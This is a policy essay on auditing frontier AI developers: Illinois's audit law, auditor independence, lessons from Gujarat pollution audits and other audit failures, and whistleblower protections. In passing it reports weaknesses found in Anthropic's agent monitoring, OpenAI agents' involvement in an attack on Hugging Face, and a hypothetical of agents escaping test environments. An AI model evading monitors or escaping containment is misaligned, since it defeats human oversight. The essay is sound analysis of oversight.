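The auditor can also repeat a test by loading the stored model file, running the same evaluation with the same settings, and comparing the scores. The scores will rarely match exactly. A model that got 42% of 200 questions right could easily get 47% of another 200 equally difficult ones, but a score of 62% would need explaining. The original testers might have used the wrong version, left out tools that help the model, or run the test several times and reported the lowest score. The auditor can repeat a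 test only if the company kept the model file and the test code, so companies should promise in their frameworks to keep both. Repeating a test also takes more technical skill than most of the audit.

### The audit that Illinois will require

Illinois's yearly audit, which starts in 2028, covers only one section of the state's act. That section requires developers to write and follow a framework, publish reports on new models, send the state summaries of the risks from internal use, and avoid materially false statements. Incident-reporting deadlines and whistleblower protections are in other sections, so the auditor does not have to check them unless the developer's framework makes promises on those subjects.

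The developer must give the auditor access to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the work, including unredacted versions of everything it publishes under the act. The provision does not mention interviews or tests on the models. An auditor could argue that logs count as materials and that questioning staff is routine under the generally accepted auditing standards the act invokes, but a reluctant developer could plausibly dispute this.

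To protect its secrets and security, the developer may require the auditor to work on its premises and may restrict note-taking and copying. The auditor could still compare two logs on the developer's computers. But another auditor who wanted to check the work later would need to see the evidence, so the auditor and developer should agree at the start on what evidence the auditor may keep or the developer must preserve.

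The auditor then writes a report on whether the developer has "substantially complied", describing any material deviations and the reasons for them, and making recommendations. The section does not define "substantially". If compliance were judged by the number of promises kept, a developer that kept 199 of 200 but skipped the main test on its most dangerous model might qualify. The skipped test should still appear in the report, because the auditor must describe material deviations.

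The report must also assess the company's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff responsible for them have been given real authority. The lead auditor has to sign it and list the personnel, the methods and the kinds of information reviewed. The list of methods may be the most useful part for outsiders, because they should be able to tell from it whether the auditor compared logs or mainly read policies.

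When the developer publishes the report, it may redact what is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe each redaction and justify it as far as those concerns allow. The developer may not redact a finding just because it is embarrassing, but it decides what to redact, and the section does not assign anyone to review its choices. The state also receives the redacted copy, and the developer may still apply the redactions if the Attorney General asks to see the report. But the developer must keep the full version until five years after it stops offering the model, so the Attorney General could presumably seek it in court.

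The act also doesn't specify which months each audit must cover or how soon the auditor must finish, though it does set how often the developer must hire an auditor.

### How much an audit can establish

Homewood and colleagues sort the evidence a reviewer might use into four tiers. Structural evidence, such as organisation charts and board minutes, describes how the company intends to govern itself. Procedural evidence includes internal reports and approval emails. Operational evidence comes from talking to staff and watching them work. Technical evidence includes test results, monitoring tools and system logs.

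The late test of model B would probably not appear in the structural evidence. An auditor might learn of it by chance from an approval email, and would see it directly in the system logs. But the cheapest review that Homewood and colleagues outline uses only structural evidence, and only the most comprehensive one includes logs. They offer the cheaper reviews because wider access costs more and creates security risks. A company that chose the cheapest one could still truthfully announce that it had passed an outside review.

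*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four levels of assurance to help readers tell such reviews apart. Level 1 matches best practice as of January 2026. At Level 2, auditors would see more confidential information, rely less on the company's word, and examine the company as a whole as well as particular models. Brundage and colleagues recommend Level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. Only at Level 4 could auditors rule out significant deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues judged that neither Level 3 nor Level 4 was yet feasible.

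If that is still true in 2028, readers of the first Illinois reports will have to assume that the developer did not try to deceive its auditor on a large scale. This assumption is reasonable for most breaches, because companies skip steps in a hurry far more often than they forge logs.

Brundage and colleagues also point out that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks, because developers keep changing their models and the software around them. The finding that tests on model A finished before March 12 will stay true, but the auditor can't keep assuming that the company still tests its models first, or that the monitoring seen in March is still switched on. They want auditors to state the conditions each finding depends on, and the finding to lapse when those conditions no longer hold. Between periodic audits, automated checks could monitor whatever changes fastest.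 For example, a program could compare server logs with test dates every night and alert the auditor to any discrepancy the next morning.

### Evaluators inside the companies

A few outside evaluators have already worked inside frontier developers. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that the first such assessment took place in March 2026, when one METR employee spent three weeks examining part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. The assessment found several previously unknown weaknesses.

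In July and August, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its agents had behaved in the attack on Hugging Face. The evaluators could not query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. They also had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

Charnock and colleagues describe these assessments as a pilot and a targeted investigation, with few evaluators, little time and a narrow scope. Neither was a compliance audit. METR was looking for weaknesses in Anthropic's monitoring, not checking whether the company had kept each promise in its framework. But an auditor with the same access, like a resident inspector at a nuclear plant, could have asked about model B on the day staff began using it.

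Amodei said in September that Anthropic was "unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluators, whom he called key to verifying that developers follow their stated safety practices. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, then also promised independent evaluators employee-like access. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support but made no commitment.

Anthropic has begun to keep its promise. On October 15, its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had started to receive employee-like access, and that the company was also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. The METR team's six members use Anthropic's equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

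The first results, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), came out on November 5 and examined how far AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative because, the company said, the details could help other developers move faster. The agreement allowed METR to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), from an earlier exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, reported that no redacted information had been important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions it marked. Deeper access seems to have given METR more evidence for its conclusions while leaving less of that evidence public.

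OpenAI's progress is harder to judge, because the only embedded assessment at OpenAI that Charnock and colleagues describe is the six-day investigation, which came before Altman's promise. They recommend that evaluators work at developers continuously, publish detailed reports at least every quarter, and get the same access as employees who do similar work. A developer that refused a request would have to tell the evaluators why. These terms would make it much easier to tell whether a company was keeping its commitment, since "employee-like access" can mean very different amounts of access.

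Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that talk of verifying and auditing is premature, because companies do not make structured, standardised claims about risk that an outsider can clearly confirm or refute, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful model would try to undermine human control. This objection is strong against certifying that a model is safe, but weaker against checking whether a test finished before April 2.

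### What a clean audit can miss

Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report would have passed an audit that checked only whether the company had written it, published it and sought outside comment. METR also assessed whether the report's argument was sound. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined the claim that, as of July, there was a low risk of catastrophic harm from models acting against their developer's intentions.

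METR's best guess was that the claim was correct, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do such harm, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. Jurkovic and colleagues called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

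The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, before the October access began, and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

METR had much better access for its later review of another section, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe had been low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. A compliance auditor would check that Anthropic had compared its models with the threshold, recorded the result and acted on it. If Anthropic honestly concluded that its models were below the threshold, the auditor would have no breach to report, even if METR disagreed.

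An aircraft can go through a formal safety process and still be unsafe, as the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod showed in 2006. On September 2, the patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had most likely escaped and ignited on a hot air duct. The Nimrod fleet had received a formal safety case about a year earlier. BAE Systems prepared it, the defence company QinetiQ acted as independent adviser, and the Ministry of Defence accepted it.

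Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official inquiry, reported in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that the people involved largely assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for more than 30 years, and treated the safety case as a paperwork exercise. BAE presented the work as finished without making clear that it had left about 40% of the hazards open and another 30% unclassified. Haddon-Cave concluded that a careful safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss of the aircraft.

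An auditor who only checked that BAE had supplied the contract's deliverables would have found nothing missing. Reading a random sample of ten hazard records would have revealed far more, because 40% of the records were still open and the sample would have had about a 99% chance of including at least one of them. But BAE could have closed every record and still been wrong about the duct, and the auditor would have needed an aircraft engineer to catch that mistake.

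## Who chooses and pays the auditor

An auditor who can find a breach may still have a reason not to report it. In most industries, the company under audit chooses the auditor, pays the fee and decides whether to hire the same firm next year. Illinois has adopted this arrangement for frontier developers.

### Why auditors report good news

Suppose reporting a breach would cost the auditor future business worth *V*. If the auditor hides the breach, there is a probability *q* that someone will find out, and the auditor will then lose *P* in damages, fines or other clients. An auditor who cared only about money would hide the breach whenever *V* is greater than *q* × *P*. If a client brings in $1 million of profit a year and would otherwise stay for five years, *V* is about $5 million. With a 5% chance of exposure, *P* would have to be more than $100 million for reporting the breach to be the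 more profitable choice.

The sum helps to explain what each of the usual remedies does, even though most auditors care about more than money and many who go easy on a client probably don't realise it. If a regulator assigns auditors at random, *V* falls almost to zero, because the client cannot rehire a lenient auditor or drop a strict one. Paying auditors a fixed fee from a common pool stops a client from withholding money or offering more, and the fee can be high enough to cover the work. Re-checking a sample of each auditor's findings raises *q*. Rotation limits *V* because the auditor will lose the client after a few years regardless, but each new auditor has to learn the business. Liability raises *P*, which does little good if exposure is very unlikely.

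The collapse of the energy company Enron in 2001 showed how weak liability can be on its own. In 2000, its auditor, Arthur Andersen, earned about $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other services. The scandal destroyed Andersen, so *P* was about as large as it could be, yet the firm had approved Enron's accounts.

### The experiment in Gujarat

The best evidence on these remedies comes from Gujarat. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year trial there of a different way to hire environmental auditors. Some of the same researchers also tested extra pollution inspections in the state.

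Since 1996, Gujarat had required its more polluting plants to hire a private auditor every year. The auditor visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured the plant's air and water pollution, and sent a report to the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. No audit firm could work for the same plant more than three years in a row, and one that filed a false report could lose its certification. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while proper measurements at a typical textile plant cost around 40,000. Auditors and plants told the researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000, a price at which the auditor had probably not measured everything.

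The trial covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly chose 233 for the new system and left the other 240 to hire their own auditors as before. They randomly assigned an auditor to each plant in the new system and paid a flat 45,000 rupees per audit from a central fund. Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to re-measure a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks and at the same point in the plant. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the colleges'. The more accurate half received 52,500 rupees, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

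The colleges also took surprise measurements at some of the plants that had hired their own auditors, to find out how often auditors lied under the old system. Pollution varies from day to day, so one mismatch proves little, but honest differences should go in both directions. These differences were skewed towards compliance. For particulates, a form of air pollution, auditors put 73% of these plants just under the legal limit (between 75% and 100% of it), while the colleges found 19% in that range. Auditors reported 7% of the plants as over the limit, and the colleges found 59%. Across all pollutants, about 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed compliance.

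The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, but auditors still placed 39% of plants just under the particulate limit, while the colleges found only 14% there. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant at a plant it had been assigned than at one under the old system, so the improvement did not come from replacing dishonest firms with honest ones.

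Plants with assigned auditors also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of the comparison plants, or 28% lower according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. The reduction was in water pollution, with no clear change in air pollution. Part of the difference comes from a few extremely high readings at comparison plants, and capping the top 1% of readings lowers the estimate to 0.11 standard deviations.

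The number of readings within the legal limits barely rose, because the dirtiest plants made most of the cuts in pollution. Those plants had the most to fear from an accurate audit, since they were the most likely to face a serious penalty. When the board's own inspectors found a plant at more than ten times the limit, the board issued a closure warning or cut off the plant's utilities over 70% of the time. It did so in under 10% of cases when a plant was over the limit but below 1.5 times it.

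Duflo and colleagues cannot say which part of the new system caused its effects. They introduced random assignment, central pay, the higher fee and the re-checks together because the sample was too small to test each one separately, and because they expected the parts to depend on each other. A higher fee alone could simply add to the auditor's profit, and re-checks alone would leave auditors competing for clients who wanted lenient audits. The accuracy bonus started a year later, and reported pollution jumped at exactly that point in the group with assigned auditors but not in the other group. This suggests that the bonus had an effect, but every assigned auditor became eligible for it at the same time, so something else could have caused the jump.

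Gujarat's officials were persuaded to change the system. The board approved random assignment, preset fees and re-checks by academics in 2012 and put the changes into effect in 2015, according to 3ie (2019), an organisation that funds evaluations of development programmes. Plants now pay for their audits again, but software picks the auditor and the price is fixed, according to J-PAL.

### What supply-chain auditors record

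Clothing and electronics brands hire auditors to check working conditions at their suppliers' factories. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed 16,795 such audits, which one large auditing company carried out at 5,819 factories in 66 countries between 2004 and 2009. The study compared audits of the same factory over time, so lasting differences between factories could not explain the results. The average audit recorded 6.5 violations.

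| Feature of the audit | Difference in violations recorded |
|---|---|
| Supplier or its agent paid, instead of the brand | 8% fewer |
| At least one auditor had audited the factory before | 4% fewer |
| Each extra training course taken by the best-trained auditor | About 0.14 more per audit |
| All-female team, compared with all-male | About 5% more |
| Mixed team, compared with all-male | 7% more |
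| Unannounced visit | About 0.2 more per audit, which could be chance |

More experienced teams also recorded more violations, though each extra year added less than the one before. A graduate degree made no clear difference.

The 8% effect is much smaller than the one in Gujarat, but the two are hard to compare. Short and colleagues counted only the violations that auditors recorded, with no later check for missed ones, and did not use random assignment. A real difference is also plausible, because the brand in the supply-chain data nearly always decided which factories to audit and who would pay. Even a supplier that paid for the audit therefore usually had little say over it, whereas the Gujarat plants both chose and paid their auditors. This suggests that choosing the auditor matters more than paying, which is somewhat reassuring for any scheme that needs developers' money.

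Short and colleagues recommend rotating the individual auditors, which is easier than changing firms. They mention that every six years California makes companies change the firm that verifies their greenhouse gas reports. But the effect of a familiar auditor was small, and in Gujarat a three-year limit on audit firms had not prevented widespread false reporting. Rotation seems to help only a little if the company can choose each successor.

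### Three failures

In August 2012, the Italian company RINA certified the Ali Enterprises clothing factory in Karachi under SA8000, a respected private standard for working conditions that covers health and safety. RINA based its decision on an inspection by a Pakistani partner. A few weeks later, a fire at the factory killed more than 250 workers. Locked emergency exits and barred windows trapped some of them, and Short and colleagues call both clear violations of the standard. Under the SA8000 scheme, the factory hires and pays the certifier.

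A Pakistani court later found that arsonists had started the fire. No auditor could have predicted the arson, but an auditor should have noticed how hard it would be to get out. Even if a manager had unlocked the exits for the day of a visit, the bars on the windows would still have been there.

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) deceived its auditor more thoroughly. From about 2001 it filled most of its breast implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical gel it had declared. PIP chose and paid its auditor, the German company TÜV Rheinland, which was government-authorised to certify medical devices as a "notified body". TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008, always with notice. The quality system looked in order on paper because PIP's staff hid the industrial silicone and its records before each visit. TÜV Rheinland did not examine the company's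 purchasing records or test an implant. French officials discovered the fraud when they inspected the factory in March 2010, after surgeons reported unusual numbers of ruptures.

A patient in Germany argued that delivery notes and invoices would have shown that PIP was not buying enough of the approved gel. In 2017 the European Court of Justice ruled that notified bodies had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or examine business records, but had to act on any evidence that a device might not comply. French courts disagreed for years about TÜV Rheinland's liability until an appeal court found it negligent in 2021, about two decades after the fraud began. The EU has since required notified bodies to make a surprise visit to each manufacturer at least once every five years. PIP would also have fooled an auditor with no financial tie to it if that auditor had announced its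 visits and read only the quality files.

Facebook's privacy assessments are the closest match to an audit of a safety framework, because the assessor was checking a programme that the company had designed. A settlement with the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which became final in 2012, required Facebook to maintain a comprehensive privacy programme and have an independent professional assess it every two years for 20 years. Facebook hired the accounting firm PwC. For the two years to February 2017, PwC concluded that the company's privacy controls were working effectively enough to give reasonable assurance. During that period, in December 2015, Facebook learned that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on its users through an outside app. Facebook later estimated that the data might have covered up to 87 million people. The heavily redacted public version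 of PwC's report did not mention the incident.

PwC tested whether the controls that Facebook had described were operating. It missed, or at least did not publicly report, that an app developer had passed on data about millions of people. The lawyer Megan Gray pointed out in 2018 that such assessments could rest largely on the company's own assertions about its programme. In 2013, PwC did find little evidence that Facebook was checking how phone makers used the data it shared with them, but *The New York Times* reported in 2018 that this finding had been blacked out in the public version.

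The FTC could approve the assessor and received the reports, but this was not enough to make the assessments useful. In 2019 it fined Facebook $5 billion and rewrote the terms. The assessor must now gather and test evidence itself instead of relying mainly on management's word, and the FTC can remove an assessor as well as approve one.

An auditor that must win the contract has a reason to accept narrow terms and announced visits. But none of these cases proves that an auditor was lenient with a client to keep the fee. TÜV Rheinland was the victim of a fraud, and PwC may have done what its terms required.

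### The independence rule in Illinois

Illinois's SB 315 bars a developer and its auditor from having a financial interest in each other. The developer may pay the auditor, but neither the payment nor its amount may depend on the results. The audit report must list any conflicts of interest that the people who did the audit had and explain how the auditor managed them.

This rules out the most blatant conflicts of interest, such as an auditor who owns shares in the developer or earns a bonus for a clean report. It does not remove the auditor's incentive to please the developer in order to be rehired. A developer may still choose any competent auditor, including one with a reputation for leniency, and replace it the following year without giving a reason.

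| Remedy | New system in the Gujarat trial | Illinois SB 315, section on audits |
|---|---|---|
| Someone else picks the auditor | Yes, at random | No, the developer picks |
| Pay from a common pool | Yes, at a fixed rate | No, the developer pays, but not according to results |
| Re-checks of a sample | Yes, 20% of readings | None |
| Rotation | A three-year limit already existed | None |
| Penalty for a false or careless audit | Loss of certification, already in the rules | None stated |

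The Illinois rule is also weaker than the law on financial audits. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, passed in 2002 after the Enron scandal, requires the lead partner on a listed company's audit to step aside after five years. It also restricts what else an auditor can sell to the client and makes members of the audit team wait a year before taking certain senior jobs there.

The statute does not define "financial interest", and the term's meaning could decide who may audit whom. Accenture is one of the organisations Anthropic is working with on independent evaluation. In December 2025 it also announced a large commercial partnership with Anthropic, under which it would train about 30,000 staff to use Claude and sell services built on it. Even if Accenture owns no shares in Anthropic, it might have a lot to lose from a damaging report. A court might call that a financial interest, or might limit the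 term to ownership and debt. The Attorney General could clarify the term by publishing an interpretation before 2028.

### A small pool of evaluators

Illinois requires an auditor to have "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting with specialists in frontier model safety. Few organisations can show that today. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* estimated in mid-2026 that the field had about a year and a half to build the necessary expertise. The most likely candidates are the large accounting and consulting firms, which know how to audit but have many commercial ties to developers, and specialist evaluators, which know the models but have less compliance experience.

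Specialists differ in how they are funded. METR says it relies on donations and does not take payment from AI companies for its evaluations, although companies have given it free access to models and computing credits. Others sell their services to developers. Donations can also create conflicts of interest. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is one of the largest funders of AI safety work. Its main donor, Dustin Moskovitz, was an early investor in Anthropic, and one of its founders, Holden Karnofsky, now works there. An evaluator it supports may still be impartial, but the Illinois rule concerns only the auditor and the developer, so it might not cover a donor's interests.

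An evaluator that takes no fee still depends on developers, because most of its work requires access that they give voluntarily and can withdraw. For a non-profit that exists to study frontier models, losing access to a leading company could do more harm than losing a contract. Brundage and colleagues note that developers can also influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments, under contracts whose terms outsiders rarely see.

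METR kept its access to Anthropic after criticizing the company's August risk report, which is fairly reassuring. But Anthropic had publicly tied its reputation to outside evaluation, and a less committed company might have withdrawn access. If an evaluator softened its criticism to protect its access, outsiders would probably not hear about it.

Staff also move between AI developers and auditors. Beth Barnes, who founded METR, and Miles Brundage, who now leads an institute that promotes AI auditing, both used to work at OpenAI. Such moves are hard to avoid in a young field, and people who have worked at a developer know where to look for problems. The risk to independence is greater when an evaluator hopes for a job at the company under review, since developers can pay far more. Brundage and colleagues recommend waiting periods for moves in both directions, public disclosure of financial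 ties, and standard contract terms so that companies cannot shop for a favourable auditor. Several of them work for organisations that might carry out such audits, so they have some interest in the market's growth, though these proposals would also restrict their own employers.

The developer's right to redact the report makes these problems worse. A reputation for accuracy can keep an auditor honest only if outsiders can tell accurate auditors from careless ones. In Illinois, outsiders will see only the redacted report, and they cannot use freedom-of-information requests to obtain any of the auditor's working papers that reach the state. A simple improvement would be to let the auditor state, in a sentence the developer cannot redact, whether the redactions affect the conclusion. METR's agreement with Anthropic already allows this.

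### Private auditors or public ones

The main argument for private auditors is that they can hire specialists quickly and pay them well. Brundage and colleagues doubt that governments alone would have the expertise, capacity and agility to oversee frontier AI. The small size of the EU's evaluation unit lends that view some support. A private firm that audits several developers can also learn from each of them and change its methods without waiting for new regulations.

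Public auditors do not need to win the company's business, and a legislature can give them powers that no contract would. French officials, rather than the firm PIP paid, exposed its fraud, but only after years. Public inspection has failed elsewhere too. Gujarat's High Court introduced private audits in 1996 because it thought official inspections were not working. Officials can also depend on politicians who want an industry to do well.

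India's 2025 national rules are meant to combine the two. Private auditors receive their assignments at random, but if a government officer disagrees with an auditor's findings, the officer's report prevails, with written reasons and senior approval. Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025* objects that this could make the private audit worthless to the company that paid for it, and that companies and regulators may duplicate each other's work. The article suggests treating an audit as valid unless officials can show a material error, a conflict of interest or a procedural flaw. That seems a better balance, since the audit would remain useful but officials could still overrule it.

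In American financial regulation, private firms audit listed companies, and the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, created in 2002, re-examines a sample of those audits and can fine or ban the firms. A levy on listed companies and brokers funds the board. In 2023 its inspectors found that auditors had not gathered enough evidence to support their opinion in about 46% of the audits they reviewed. The board tends to pick riskier audits, so the overall rate is probably lower, but clients and investors were unlikely to find these weaknesses themselves. Brundage and colleagues want a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI.

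Illinois could go further at little cost, because there are only about ten frontier developers. The state could accredit perhaps six auditors and, for each developer, pick one at random from those with no ties to it. A new auditor might need months to understand a developer's systems, so each assignment could last three years; Duflo and colleagues suggest longer terms where learning about a client is expensive. Developers could object to an auditor for a stated reason, such as close work with a rival, but could not nominate a replacement. Illinois will charge large developers a share of its administrative costs, according to METR, and could collect audit fees in the same way.

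Even if auditors were assigned at random, their work would need re-checking. A state official or a second auditor could repeat a fifth of the tests, such as comparing server logs with the dates of safety evaluations. If an auditor had falsified three findings, and each had an independent 20% chance of a re-check, the chance of catching at least one would be 49%. With ten false findings, it would be 89%. Re-checks should be easier than in Gujarat, where pollution could change between visits, because logs will stay the same if the developer has to preserve them. But the act lets developers forbid auditors to copy or remove material, and its audit section gives officials no right to inspect for themselves. Until that changes, the state will probably learn of a careless audit only after an accident or from someone who works at the company.

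## How an insider's report becomes a verified finding

An engineer on a testing team may know that a promised safety test did not run on schedule, months before an auditor compares the logs. But the engineer's report is only a lead, and the official who receives it has to determine whether it describes a breach and find records or a second witness to confirm it, if possible without letting the company guess who reported it.

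### How much insiders reveal

Employees expose more corporate fraud than either auditors or securities regulators, but still only a minority of it. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010) traced how 216 alleged frauds at large American companies came to light between 1996 and 2004. Employees revealed about 17% of the cases that management did not disclose itself, auditors revealed 10%, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, revealed 7%. The study could include only frauds that somebody exposed, so it cannot measure how often employees knew about fraud and kept quiet.

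Campaigners often quote a higher figure. Ganz and Koch (2026), in *AI Whistleblowing Law*, a guide for legislators, write that whistleblower protections uncover 40% of fraud, compared with 16.5% for internal audits. They took the numbers from a law review article. The original source appears to be a survey of fraud examiners in which the 40% covered tips of every kind, only about half of them from employees. The survey also dealt largely with staff who stole from their employer, which managers usually want to hear about, whereas they may be less willing to hear that they released a model without testing it.

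Workplace complaints are a poor guide to where violations occur. Weil and Pyles (2005), in *Why Complain?*, compared complaints to federal labour regulators with estimates of how many employers in each industry were breaking the rules. They found roughly one complaint for every 130 violations of the overtime rules, and the industries with the most complaints were not consistently the worst offenders. Workers complain only if they know their rights and expect to gain more than they risk. Staff at AI developers are better informed than most workers, but many would be risking a very well-paid job, so a lack of complaints is weak evidence that a developer is following its safety processes.

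Few insiders see every part of a breach. The engineer who runs an evaluation knows whether it finished, but may not know whether another team ran a substitute. Someone in security can see that monitoring was off for a weekend without knowing which models were running. A researcher on another team may notice only that a new model appeared in an internal tool before its tests were due to end. Directors mostly hear what executives choose to tell them.

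### Who may report, and what

California protects two groups of people in different ways. One is the "covered employee", which SB 53, as the California Legislature passed it, defines as someone "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". These employees may report that their company has broken SB 53, or that a catastrophic risk poses a specific and substantial danger to the public, even if the company has broken no law.

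All other employees rely on the state's general whistleblower law, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, which covers reports of legal violations in any industry. SB 53 expressly leaves this wider protection in place. Since the act makes it a violation for a large developer not to follow its own framework, an employee of any rank who reasonably believes that the company skipped a required test can report it under section 1102.5. The act's narrow definition therefore matters less for reports about process compliance than for reports of dangers that break no law.

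*Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the legal research institute LawAI, points out that nobody yet knows how narrow the class of protected employees is. The definition of a critical safety incident includes harmful theft of model weights, so a broad reading could cover anyone who works on information security. A narrow reading might cover only safety team members who deal with catastrophic risk. An employee considering reporting a danger has to guess which reading a court would adopt.

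Illinois copied the special class of covered employees and added a broader protection. The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 0538*, the final text of SB 315, also lets covered employees report to the state's emergency management agency. It amends the Illinois Whistleblower Act to protect any employee who discloses a violation of SB 315 in good faith. The amendment does not specify who must receive the disclosure, so METR thinks it may protect someone who goes to the press.

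The EU's Whistleblower Directive covers people who learn of a breach through their work, including contractors, suppliers and former staff. It covers breaches of the AI Act from August 2, 2026, according to eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*.

| Rule or channel | Who | What they may report | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, special rules | Employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents | Violations of SB 53; specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk | Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager, or a covered colleague who can act on it |
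| California's general law | Any employee | Violations of any state or federal law, including SB 53 | Any government agency, a manager, or a colleague who can act on it |
| Illinois SB 315, special rules (from 2027) | Same class as in SB 53 | Violations of SB 315; the same kind of danger | As in SB 53, plus the emergency management agency |
| Illinois Whistleblower Act | Any employee | Violations of law; substantial and specific danger to employees, public health or safety | A government agency, supervisor, officer or board member; no recipient specified for violations of SB 315 |
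| EU Whistleblower Directive | Anyone who learned of it through work | Breaches of listed EU laws, now including the AI Act | The company, the authorities, and in limited cases the public |
| AI Office's whistleblower tool | Anyone professionally connected to a provider, in any country | Possible breaches of the AI Act and other harmful practices | The AI Office |

The last two rows do not cover the same people. A safety researcher in San Francisco can use the AI Office's tool, but the Directive protects only people whose contracts fall under EU law. California's general law might not help either, because the AI Act is neither state nor federal law. *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025), from the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that helps insiders find lawyers, adds that the SEC's whistleblower programme might protect an American who could show that the company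 had misled its shareholders. If the same facts also broke SB 53, the researcher could report that breach to the Attorney General with California's protection. But the company might still retaliate and argue that it was reacting to the report to the AI Office.

### The people and dangers left out

The whistleblower protections in California's SB 53 cover only employees, although developers often hire contractors for safety evaluations and red-teaming (deliberately attacking a model to find its weaknesses). The protections also exclude outside evaluators, such as METR's evaluators inside Anthropic. If they told the Attorney General that a promised test had not taken place, SB 53 would not stop Anthropic from ending their access.

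Insiders who report to an official would have some protection against a lawsuit. LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* explains that, since 2016, US federal law has given people immunity for revealing trade secrets to an official in confidence, if they do so solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The immunity does not cover warnings about dangers that break no law. The proposed federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act would cover contractors, as the EU Whistleblower Directive already does.

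Another gap affects safety researchers, who are the people most likely to notice a problem. They report concerns as a routine part of their work, and Ganz and Koch warn that an employer could argue that they were "merely doing their job" and not blowing the whistle. California's general law rules out this argument, because it applies whether or not reporting is among the employee's duties. The employer therefore can't use it against a researcher who reports a skipped test that the framework required. SB 53's special rules do not include the same wording, so a researcher who warns of a catastrophic danger that breaks no law depends on a court to read the same protection into the new act, even though the special rules apply only to people with this kind of job.

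SB 53 also sets a high threshold for reporting a danger, since it defines a catastrophic risk as one involving more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. LawAI says a risk of 49 deaths would apparently not qualify. New York's general whistleblower law, which staff covered by the RAISE Act will rely on, has no such minimum, and neither does the Illinois Whistleblower Act.

SB 53 protects employees who have "reasonable cause to believe" that their information shows a danger, even if no harm has occurred and they turn out to be wrong. Some critics have understated this protection. The San Francisco Public Press, for example, reported that employees generally have it only once harm has occurred, or if they correctly predict a catastrophe. But it is hard to have reasonable cause to believe that a model could cause a billion dollars of damage when specialists disagree about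 what it can do.

Suppose an OpenAI employee had wanted to warn the state in June 2026 that agents kept escaping from their test environments. The employee might have struggled to show that this could lead to a catastrophe on the scale SB 53 requires. It would have been safer to report that the company had broken a promise about containment, if its framework made one, or had misled the public about how securely it ran its tests. Insiders in California will often do better describing a danger as a breach of process, so staff have less to report when their company's framework is vague.

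### Why California narrowed its rules

Early drafts of SB 53 protected contractors, board members and corporate officers as well as employees. An expert panel convened by Governor Gavin Newsom also recommended covering all workers and third parties. Legislators replaced the broad version in early September 2025, shortly before the final votes.

Sunny Gandhi of Encode, which co-sponsored the bill, told the San Francisco Public Press that AI companies had worried about insiders revealing proprietary information. Encode wanted to balance those concerns against protecting the public, and thought that covering too many people might lead to more misuse of the protections. Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, said he could not recall the details. His communications director told the newspaper, for *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, that the governor's office, technology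 companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics had all joined the discussions.

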